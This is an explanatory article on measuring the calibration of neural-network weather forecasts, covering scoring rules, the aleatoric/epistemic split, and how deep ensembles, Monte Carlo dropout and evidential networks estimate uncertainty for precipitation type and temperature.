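# Calibration of deterministic ensembles and single evidential networks: the effect of ensemble size, dropout rate and loss weight

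## What calibration means and how it is measured

A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn inputs into predictions. In *Evidential Deep Learning*, Schreck, Gagne and colleagues (2024) trained networks to forecast the type of winter precipitation. The networks take temperature, dewpoint and wind at regular heights up to five kilometres, and output the probabilities of rain, snow, sleet and freezing rain. Whether a forecaster should act on a 70% forecast of freezing rain depends on how often freezing rain follows such a forecast, and on whether the training data included enough similar weather to support that probability.

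There are two main ways to estimate how much to trust a network's prediction. One is to run many ordinary networks, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ. The other is to train a single evidential network, which outputs a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Running one network takes less computation than running twenty, but whether it matches the twenty in both accuracy and calibration can depend on the choice of score, because the usual scores measure different things.

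### Four properties of a forecast

*Accuracy* is how close forecasts are to what happened. For labels, it is the share of cases in which the most probable outcome occurred; for numbers, it is measured by the size of the error. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines a predictor $p$ as perfectly calibrated if $E[y \mid p(x)=v]=v$ for every value $v$ it issues, where $y$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. For example, if rain forecasts are perfectly calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. *Sharpness*, as defined in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), is how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharp forecasts give probabilities near 0 or 1, or narrow ranges for quantities such as temperature.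 Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be computed before the outcomes are known. *Discrimination* is how much the forecasts differ between cases with different outcomes.

A forecaster can have any one of these without the other three. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of rain for each of 100 days. A forecast counts as right if it is on the correct side of 50%, and a coin toss decides any forecast of exactly 50%.

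| Forecast of rain | Days with rain | Share right | Calibrated | Sharp | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 50 | 50% | yes | no | no |
| 100% every day | 50 | 50% | no | yes | no |
| 45% on wet days, 40% on dry days | 50 | 50% | no | no | yes |
| 45% every day | 10 | 90% | no | no | no |

The forecasts of 45% and 40% are badly wrong at face value, but they separate wet from dry days perfectly, so anyone who noticed the pattern could convert them into perfect forecasts. Forecasts that cannot tell wet days from dry ones can be highly accurate only where one outcome is much more common, as in the last row. Where half the days are wet, they cannot beat 50% accuracy. Freezing rain is rare, so high accuracy on precipitation types can hide an inability to tell it from the other types.

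Calibration matters because it lets people act on a forecast without knowing how it was made. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. It is therefore better to carry an umbrella whenever the probability of rain is at least 0.1. With a calibrated forecast, this rule works as well as its user expects, even if the forecaster's knowledge is poor. But the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. Gopalan and Hu point out that a predictor of disease risk can be calibrated for the whole population but miscalibrated for a small group of patients with a particular medical history.

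An ensemble of calibrated networks is not necessarily calibrated. Suppose two calibrated networks use independent evidence, and rain and no rain are equally likely beforehand. When both networks give an 80% chance of rain, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%, but the average of their forecasts is 80%. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) cites a 2021 result by Wu and Gales that individually calibrated networks can form an underconfident ensemble.

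### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A 50% forecast can mean that snow and sleet are about equally likely in the given conditions, or that the network's training data included very few similar conditions. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcome that the inputs do not explain. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what the model has learned, and more data could reduce it.

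Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2023), in *Creating and evaluating uncertainty estimates with neural networks for environmental-science applications*, explain why it is misleading to call the aleatoric part "irreducible", as many texts do. Mathematicians use "aleatoric" only for true randomness, while machine-learning researchers apply it to all uncertainty that originates in their dataset. Adding a new, informative input shrinks the aleatoric part, because the inputs then explain more. The epistemic part may grow at the same time, since the network has a more complicated relationship to learn from the same number of examples. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention, not a fact about the data.

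The usual way to compute the split is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X])$$

For an ensemble, $Y$ is the quantity to forecast and $X$ is the randomly chosen member that forecasts it (not the network's input, which many papers also write as $x$). The aleatoric part, $E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]$, is the average of the members' variances. The epistemic part, $\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X])$, is the variance of the members' means, which measures how much they disagree.

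Suppose network A forecasts a temperature of 1 °C with variance 1, and network B forecasts 5 °C with variance 3. The aleatoric part of the ensemble's variance is the average of the two variances, (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The average forecast is 3 °C and each network's forecast is 2 degrees from it, so the epistemic part is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The total variance is 6, which is a standard deviation of about 2.4 °C. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses an equivalent formula, which adds each network's variance to its squared mean, averages the results and subtracts the square of the overall mean. This also gives (1 + 1 + 3 + 25)/2 − 9 = 6. If the two networks forecast temperatures without variances, only the epistemic part of 4 would remain and the ensemble's spread would be too small.

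The same arithmetic works for class probabilities. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If two members give freezing rain probabilities of 90% and 50%, the aleatoric part is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, the epistemic part is 0.04, and the total is 0.21. Some researchers use entropy instead of variance. The entropy of the average forecast is then the average entropy of the members (aleatoric) plus the mutual information (epistemic), which in this example gives 0.88 = 0.73 + 0.15 bits.

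The law is an identity, so it holds even when the members' predictions are wrong. If both networks learned the same mistake, they don't disagree, and the epistemic term is zero. We can check the total against the weather that occurs, but we can't check the split this way. For classes, the total depends only on the members' average probability, so it doesn't show how much they disagree. The total of 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, and it would be the same if both members had given 70%.

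### Scores for class probabilities

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome. For a single case with $K$ classes, it is

$$\frac1K\sum_k(p_k-y_k)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the forecast probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if that class occurred and 0 if not. The score for a whole dataset, $\mathrm{BS}$, is the average over its $N$ cases.

A forecast of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 0.03 if the 70% class occurs and 0.33 if another does. A perfect forecast scores 0. Some papers leave out the division by $K$, which makes their scores $K$ times larger. The *Brier skill score*, $\mathrm{BSS}=1-\mathrm{BS}/\mathrm{BS}_{\mathrm{clim}}$, compares the forecast's score with that of climatology, a forecast that always gives the long-run frequency of each class. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than climatology, and negative for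 worse ones. The forecaster who gave 45% every day in the dry town was right 90% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.2125. Climatology scores 0.09 there, so the forecaster's skill score is −1.36.

A single Brier score combines the effects of poor calibration and of forecasts that barely vary, although statisticians can split it into components for the two. A more serious limitation here is that it uses only the average probability, so an ensemble whose members all give 70% gets the same score as one whose members range from 40% to 100% around the same average. The expected calibration error and the negative log-likelihood for classes also use only the average, so none of the three scores tests epistemic uncertainty.

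The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Since a network rarely issues exactly the same probability twice, researchers sort the cases into bins of similar confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $B_m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence of all predictions in the bin. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) sets out the common version for several classes, which uses only the probability of the top class and ignores those of the other three precipitation types. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence as a curve, which follows the diagonal when forecasts are calibrated.

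Opposite errors inside a bin can cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. If a bin holds 100 forecasts of 65%, of which 75 come true, and 100 forecasts of 75%, of which 65 come true, both groups are off by ten points. Yet the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so it adds nothing to the ECE. The ECE estimate also changes with the number of bins, and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes it as biased. Finer bins do not solve these problems. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can consistently estimate the squared version of the ECE from finite data without assumptions about the data.

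Even the exact, unbinned ECE can change sharply when the forecasts barely change. In a town where half the days are wet, a forecast of 50% every day has an ECE of zero. Changing the forecast to 50.1% on wet days and 49.9% on dry days improves it slightly but raises the ECE to 0.499. A difference of a point or two in ECE between an ensemble and an evidential network is therefore weak evidence by itself that one is better calibrated.

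The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average over cases of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the class that occurred. The value for a single case is 0.36 when $p$ is 70%, 2.3 when it is 10% and 6.9 when it is 0.1%. Unlike the ECE, the NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The NLL's weakness is that it has no upper limit, so a handful of confident mistakes can dominate the average over thousands of cases.

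### Scores for numerical forecasts

For a quantity such as temperature, the basic measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error, $\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (y_n-\hat y_n)^2}$, where $\hat y_n$ is the central forecast. It ignores stated uncertainty altogether. The NLL does include it. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the NLL is, apart from a constant,

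$$\ln\sigma+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For an error of 3 degrees, this score is 4.5 if the stated $\sigma$ is 1, 1.6 if it is 3 and 2.3 if it is 9, so stating too little or too much uncertainty raises it. However, the score combines accuracy and calibration. A network that always errs by 1 degree and states a $\sigma$ of 0.8 scores 0.56, better than the 1.19 of a network that always errs by 2 degrees and states a $\sigma$ of 2, although only the second states its errors correctly. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is another proper scoring rule, and is less sensitive to extreme misses. It is the integral of the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value. For a point forecast, it equals the absolute error.

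*Coverage* is the fraction of observations that fall inside their prediction intervals, or the share of cases with $l_n\le y_n\le u_n$ if the interval in case $n$ runs from $l_n$ to $u_n$. A 90% interval should have 90% coverage. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, name coverage and the log-likelihood as the two main approaches to testing uncertainty in regression. Coverage does not measure interval width, so a forecaster could reach 90% by giving absurdly wide intervals in nine cases out of ten and absurdly narrow ones in the tenth.

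The *probability integral transform* (PIT) checks all intervals at once. For each case, take the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ and compute $F(y)$, the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the observed value. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their histogram is flat. A U shape usually means that observations land in the tails too often, so the forecasts are underdispersive. A hump in the middle means overdispersive forecasts, and a slope means bias. Forecasters still read the shapes this way, for example in *SimCast-S2S* (2026), a model for precipitation weeks ahead. The PIT deviation score condenses the histogram into one number:

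$$\mathrm{PITD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\frac{N_m}{N}-\frac{1}{M}\right)^2}$$

with $N_m$ of the $N$ cases in bin $m$. The PITD skill score is $1-\mathrm{PITD}/\mathrm{PITD}_{\mathrm{worst}}$, where the worst case puts everything in one end bin. High values can flatter. Take ten bins with 20% of cases in each end bin and 7.5% in each of the other eight. The PITD is 0.05, the worst possible value is 0.3, and the skill score is a respectable 0.83, yet the forecaster's 80% intervals contain only 60% of the observations. Chance matters too. With ten bins and 100 cases, a perfect forecaster would typically have a PITD of about 0.03, and *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) recommends a comparison with that kind of baseline.

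A flat PIT histogram does not prove calibration. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. In each round nature drew a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$, and then drew the outcome from $N(\mu,1)$. Four imaginary forecasters took part:

| Forecaster | Forecast issued | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | NLL | CRPS |
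|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $N(\mu,1)$ | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | $N(0,2)$ | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | equal mix of $N(\mu,1)$ and $N(\mu\pm1,1)$, sign random | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | at random $N(\mu+\tfrac12,1)$, $N(\mu-\tfrac12,1)$ or $N(\mu,1.69)$ | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

All four histograms were essentially flat, and the coverages were close to correct. Hamill's forecaster is never right about the distribution. A third of the forecasts are too high, a third too low and a third too wide, but these errors cancel in the histogram. The name comes from Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), where Hamill also warns that a U shape can come from bias that changes with the situation rather than too little spread.

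The *spread–skill diagram* is one remedy. It groups cases by predicted standard deviation (the spread) and plots the RMSE of each group against its spread. Calibrated forecasts lie on the one-to-one line, and forecasts with more error than spread are underdispersive. Hamill's forecaster fails this test because its RMSE is $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx1.12$ where its stated spread is 1, and 1 where its stated spread is 1.3. In the 2023 preprint of their weather study, Schreck and colleagues accordingly treated a model as calibrated only if it had both a flat PIT histogram and a one-to-one spread–skill relation.

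Even the pair can miss a fault. The unfocused forecaster's mean is half a unit off every time, yet its spread and RMSE are both 1.12, which puts it exactly on the line. A plot of average outcome against predicted mean reveals the fault, since outcomes average only about 1.6 when that forecaster's mean is 2. The climatological forecaster passes even this check, with a single point on the line. Its forecast is calibrated but useless for telling one day from another, so discrimination needs a separate measure.

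### The discard test

The *discard test* comes closest to the road forecaster's problem of when to trust a prediction. Sort the cases by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain ones step by step, and recompute the error on the rest. If the uncertainty is informative, the error falls. The discard improvement score is the average fall per step,

$$\mathrm{DI}=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}(\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_{j+1}),$$

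where $\varepsilon_j$ is the error at the $j$-th of $J$ discard levels. All the intermediate values cancel in this sum, so the score depends only on the first and last errors, and researchers should show the whole curve.

A discard test removes the most uncertain forecasts first and tracks the mean error of the rest. It uses only the order of the uncertainties, so it cannot distinguish uncertainties that are ten times too small from correct ones. For example, if four forecasts have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees and stated uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, removing the most uncertain forecast each time lowers the mean error from 2.5 to 2, 1.5 and 1. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten makes them match the errors exactly but leaves the discard curve unchanged. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) has the same limit, because it measures only the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction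 has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one.

Published work does not always distinguish ranking quality from calibration. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), on forecasting new storms up to an hour ahead, describes the discard test as a check on ranking quality but then takes the falling curves as a sign of well-calibrated uncertainty, when they are evidence only of good ranking. Schreck and colleagues acknowledge that the test "may not be a true calibration metric", but they rely on it for precipitation type, where a PIT histogram does not apply because the outcome is a label. They add that classification still lacks an equivalent of the PIT and spread–skill checks they used for regression. If the discard curve is good, the road forecaster can justifiably set aside the most uncertain tenth of the forecasts, but cannot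 read the uncertainty values as the size of the likely error.

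## How an ensemble and an evidential network each produce an uncertainty estimate

A discard test needs an uncertainty value for every forecast, but an ordinary network does not produce one that reflects the limits of its training. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are fixed after training, so it always gives the same output for the same input. Another network with slightly different weights might fit the training data equally well but produce a different forecast.

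The standard Bayesian remedy is to average over all plausible weights. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, write the averaged forecast as

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\int P(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta ,$$

where $x$ is the input, $D$ the training data and $\theta$ the weights. $P(y\mid x,\theta)$ is the forecast of a single network, and $p(\theta\mid D)$ is how plausible its weights are given the data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a typical neural network, so researchers replace it with an average over $M$ sets of weights. The ensemble recipes differ in how they obtain those sets. An evidential network keeps one set of weights and gets its uncertainty from the form of its output.

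### Three ensemble recipes

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the training data. The loss usually has many local minima, so different starting weights tend to lead to different final weights. A *deep ensemble* relies on these differences. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks of the same design independently (five by default), each from different random weights and on the whole training set in a different random order, then average their forecasts. They also describe an optional step, adversarial training, which adds training inputs shifted by about 1% of their range in the direction that most increases each network's loss. This smooths the forecasts around the training examples.

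The members of a deep ensemble all learn from the same data, so if volunteers often report wet snow as sleet, twenty networks trained on those reports may all classify wet snow as sleet.

A *cross-validation ensemble* varies the training data instead. The modeller divides the training cases into $k$ parts, called folds, and trains $k$ networks, holding out a different fold each time to check the network's progress. In *Evidential Deep Learning*, Schreck and colleagues use 20 folds, so each network trains on 95% of the cases and any two networks share 18 of their 19 training folds. Unlike in a deep ensemble, the number of networks determines how much data each one trains on. With five folds, each network would train on only 80% of the cases.

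An older way to vary the data is bagging, which draws each member's training set at random with replacement. Each set contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, far fewer than each member of a 20-fold ensemble trains on. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and they note that deep networks usually perform better with more data.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained network. Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting by setting the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Modellers normally switch it off for prediction, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the network $T$ times on the same input, with different units dropped each time, and treat the $T$ outputs as the members of an ensemble. This works with any network that was trained with dropout.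 Schreck and colleagues use 20 runs in the journal version of their study and 100 in the preprint. How much the runs differ depends on the dropout rate, which the modeller usually chooses.

Gal and Ghahramani derive the method from Bayesian statistics by showing that training with dropout approximates inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more natural to think of dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights, at least when nobody has tuned the dropout rate on the training data. They argue that any sensible approximation to $p(\theta\mid D)$ has to depend on $D$. In Gal and Ghahramani's formulas, $p$ is the probability of *keeping* a unit, so the dropout rate is $1-p$.

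The networks in a deep ensemble can settle in different minima of the loss, so their solutions can differ more than the runs of a dropout network, which are all variations on one trained solution. In a 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg associate the strongest uncertainty estimates with methods that cover several minima, and they still call deep ensembles the gold standard.

### From the members' outputs to a variance

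Suppose the $M$ members of an ensemble give sleet the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with average $\bar p$. The law of total variance then becomes

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}=\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

The aleatoric sum equals $\bar p$ minus the average of the $p_m^2$. The epistemic sum equals the average of the $p_m^2$ minus $\bar p^2$. When the two sums are added, the average of the $p_m^2$ cancels, which leaves $\bar p-\bar p^2$.

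If five members predict probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the aleatoric part of the variance is 0.22, the epistemic part is 0.02 and the total is 0.24. The disagreement between members makes up only a twelfth of the total variance, even though forecasts ranging from 20% to 60% would worry most users. With several precipitation types, the analyst repeats the calculation for each type and can add up the results.

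The aleatoric part can be nonzero only because each member outputs a probability. If the members output only labels, every $p_m$ would be 0 or 1, every product $p_m(1-p_m)$ would be zero, and all the variance in the formula would come from disagreement between members.

The same thing happens in regression when each member outputs a single number. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average outcome for each input, but not the variation around it. If temperatures under certain conditions vary with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the training data include thousands of such cases, all the members will learn nearly the same average. Their spread will be close to zero, but the observations will still vary by 2 °C. In the law of total variance, the term $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)$ is 0 for each member. Adding members does not help, because they all omit the variation around the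 average.

Instead of a single number, each member can output a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and be trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Each training case has only one outcome, but the network can still learn a variance because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Across a group of similar cases, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the group's mean squared error. On 20 points from the curve $y=x^3$ with added noise, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that a learned variance measured uncertainty better than the spread of predictions from networks that output a single number.

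The ensemble forecast is an equal mixture of the members' bell curves, simplified to a single bell curve with the same mean and variance. The single curve can hide disagreement between members. If one network forecasts 1 °C with variance 1 and another forecasts 5 °C with variance 3, the single curve peaks at 3 °C, although the mixture makes temperatures near 3 °C less likely than temperatures near 1 °C or 5 °C.

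Monte Carlo dropout with bare-number outputs has a partial substitute for the missing term. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant $\tau^{-1}$ to the variance of the $T$ runs, with

$$\tau=\frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

$N$ is the number of training cases, $l$ is a length scale that expresses prior beliefs about the function, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, which is unrelated to the evidential loss weight. The constant is the same for every input, so it cannot show that temperatures vary more near a weather front than in settled air.

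In classification, an ensemble of deterministic networks has an aleatoric term because its members output probabilities. In regression it has none unless the modeller adds a variance output. Schreck and colleagues added one to each member of their regression ensemble, which makes the comparison with an evidential network fairer.

### Evidential classification

A single evidential network outputs a distribution over possible probability forecasts. The width of this distribution serves the same purpose as the disagreement between members' forecasts in an ensemble: it estimates uncertainty.

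For class probabilities, the usual choice is the *Dirichlet distribution*. With $K$ classes it has $K$ positive parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, and its density at a set of probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ is proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k-1}$. The sum $S=\sum_k\alpha_k$ determines how concentrated the distribution is, and the average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$.

The parameters behave like counts. If they all equal 1, every possible set of probabilities is equally likely. If an observer starts with this uniform distribution and then sees class $k$ occur $N_k$ times, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $1+N_k$. *Evidential Deep Learning* gives an example in which an observer sees 10 cases of rain, 5 of snow, 2 of sleet and 3 of freezing rain under the same conditions, which changes $\alpha$ from $(1,1,1,1)$ to $(11,6,3,4)$.

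Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, train a network to predict the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. For each input, the network produces $K$ non-negative values $e_k$, called the evidence, and the parameters are $\alpha_k=e_k+1$. The network is nearly the same as an ordinary classifier, which ends with a softmax function that converts raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. Sensoy and colleagues replace the softmax with a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses a smooth alternative, softplus, which is $\ln(1+e^z)$ for a raw output $z$.

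An evidence value of 10 for rain means that training has led the network to output 10 for such an input. It is not a count of similar cases in the training data, which may contain a thousand or none.

The added 1 comes from subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with incomplete evidence. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) gives the general rule as $\alpha_k=e_k+K a_k$, where the base rates $a_k$ are the probabilities used when there is no evidence. Equal base rates of $1/K$ give $\alpha_k=e_k+1$. A precipitation network with no evidence therefore forecasts a 25% chance of freezing rain, far above its long-run frequency. Base rates taken from climatology would avoid this.

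Subjective logic also supplies a simple measure of uncertainty. Each class gets a belief mass $b_k=e_k/S$, and the mass left over is

$$u=\frac{K}{S}.$$

The belief masses and $u$ sum to 1. With no evidence, $u=1$.

For $\alpha=(11,6,3,4)$, the sum $S$ is 24. The probability of rain is 11/24 = 0.458, slightly below the observed share of 10/20, because the four added ones pull it towards 25%. Snow gets 0.250, sleet 0.125 and freezing rain 0.167. The belief masses are 0.417, 0.208, 0.083 and 0.125, which leaves $u$ = 4/24 = 0.167. (That $u$ equals the probability of freezing rain here is a coincidence.)

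The law of total variance applies to the Dirichlet distribution as well. Here the possible probability forecasts take the place of the ensemble members. With $\hat p_k=\alpha_k/S$,

$$\text{epistemic}=\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1},\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)-\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}.$$

For rain, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is 0.248. The epistemic variance is 0.248/25, or about 0.0099, and the aleatoric variance is about 0.238. The square root of 0.0099 is about 0.10, so the network's output amounts to a 46% chance of rain, give or take ten percentage points. Other amounts of evidence give different results:

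| Evidence for rain, snow, sleet, freezing rain | $S$ | Probability of rain | $u$ | Aleatoric variance (rain) | Epistemic variance (rain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.0375 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 24 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.0075 |
| 10, 5, 2, 3 | 24 | 0.458 | 0.167 | 0.238 | 0.0099 |
| 100, 50, 20, 30 | 204 | 0.495 | 0.020 | 0.249 | 0.0012 |

An ordinary classifier would output 25% for each of the four types whether it had no evidence or equal evidence for all of them. The evidential network also outputs $u$, which is higher when there is no evidence.

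The evidential formulas also limit how large the epistemic variance can be relative to the aleatoric variance. The ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance is exactly $1/S$ for every class, and since $S$ is never below $K$, it can be at most a quarter when there are four precipitation types. An ensemble has no such limit, so its epistemic part can be anything from none of the variance to all of it. Schreck and colleagues report that aleatoric uncertainty exceeded epistemic uncertainty for precipitation type, and the preprint attributes this to variability in the data. This result is a finding about the forecasts only for the ensemble, because the evidential network's formulas guarantee it.

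Researchers measure the uncertainty of an evidential classifier in different ways. Sensoy and colleagues define it as $u$, but use the entropy of the average probabilities when they compare their network with other methods. This entropy depends only on those averages, so it cannot distinguish a lack of evidence from equal evidence for every class. *Calibrated and uncertain?* uses the standard deviation of the Dirichlet distribution.

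### The classification loss

The training data contain no correct values for the evidence, so the loss has to shape it indirectly. Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses and chose one based on squared error, because the others produced excessive belief masses and less stable results. The squared error is averaged over the whole Dirichlet distribution. For one training case, with $y_k=1$ for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, the result is

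$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right].$$

The squared difference measures the error of the average forecast, as in the Brier score. The remaining term is the epistemic variance. If the network outputs $(11,6,3,4)$ and rain falls, the errors sum to 0.399 and the variances to 0.027, for a loss of 0.43. If freezing rain falls instead, the loss is 1.01. The error makes up most of the loss in both cases. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance is always smaller than the error for each class, and that the error falls when the network adds evidence for the correct class.

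This loss does not stop the network from producing evidence for wrong classes. Suppose that many training cases with a certain temperature profile are rain and a few are sleet. Reducing the evidence for rain would improve the sleet forecasts, but it would worsen the more numerous rain forecasts and raise the total loss. The network therefore keeps strong evidence for rain even when sleet falls. Sensoy and colleagues would prefer the total evidence to shrink to zero in cases that the network cannot classify correctly, so they add a penalty:

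$$\lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left[D(p\mid\tilde\alpha)\,\big\|\,D(p\mid(1,\dots,1))\right],\qquad \tilde\alpha_k=y_k+(1-y_k)\,\alpha_k .$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $D$ is the Dirichlet distribution. The formula for $\tilde\alpha$ resets the parameter of the correct class to 1 and keeps the others, so the penalty applies only to evidence for incorrect classes and is zero when there is none.

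The weight is $\lambda_t=\min(1,t/10)$, where $t$ is the epoch number. It rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data) and then stays at 1. Sensoy and colleagues raise it gradually because a strong penalty at the start could push the network to assign zero evidence to every case it misclassifies, including cases it would later have learned to classify correctly.

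At full weight, the penalty for $(11,6,3,4)$ is 1.60 if rain falls, which brings the total loss to 2.03, and 2.50 if freezing rain falls, which brings it to 3.51. A network that outputs no evidence has a loss of 0.90, whatever falls. The total for $(11,6,3,4)$ is above 0.90 for all four precipitation types, so minimising this loss would never lead to it, even in conditions where rain, snow, sleet and freezing rain occurred in exactly those proportions. The example shows how to read a Dirichlet distribution, but it is not a guide to the counts a trained network would output. Later mathematical work raises further doubts about what the network's evidence means.

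Epistemic uncertainty also means different things for the two methods. An ensemble estimates how much the forecast would change with other plausible weights. An evidential network uses a single set of weights, so, as Ulmer and colleagues note, it cannot estimate epistemic uncertainty through the distribution of the weights. It can instead represent *distributional* uncertainty, which arises when an input does not resemble the training data.

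Ulmer and colleagues compared the methods on measurements of iris flowers from three species. They trained an ensemble of 50 networks, a dropout network run 50 times and a single evidential network like Sensoy and colleagues', then tested each on a point far from any training data. The ensemble and the dropout network gave more probability to two of the species than to the third, while the evidential network's distribution was almost uniform, as it should be. This result, from one point and one small dataset, shows what the evidential method can do when it works, but Ulmer and colleagues say that well-behaved estimates can be hard to obtain.

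### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extend the idea to numerical forecasts. They assume that the outcome $y$ comes from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A network that outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a single estimate of each. An evidential network outputs a distribution over both:

$$\mu\sim N\!\left(\gamma,\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta).$$

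Here $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown variances, and the combined distribution of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ is called *normal-inverse-gamma*. The network has four outputs for each quantity that it forecasts. The central forecast is $\gamma$. The numbers $\nu$ and $\alpha$ act as counts of imagined observations that support the mean and the variance, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the variance. Amini and colleagues use softplus to keep $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive, and add 1 to $\alpha$ because the formulas for the uncertainties require $\alpha>1$:

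$$\text{aleatoric}=E[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

With $\alpha=3$, $\beta=2$ and $\nu=4$, the aleatoric variance is 2/2 = 1 and the epistemic variance is 2/(4 × 2) = 0.25. The total variance is 1.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.12. The epistemic variance is always the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$. Because $\nu$ can be any positive number, the epistemic variance can be the larger of the two, unlike in evidential classification.

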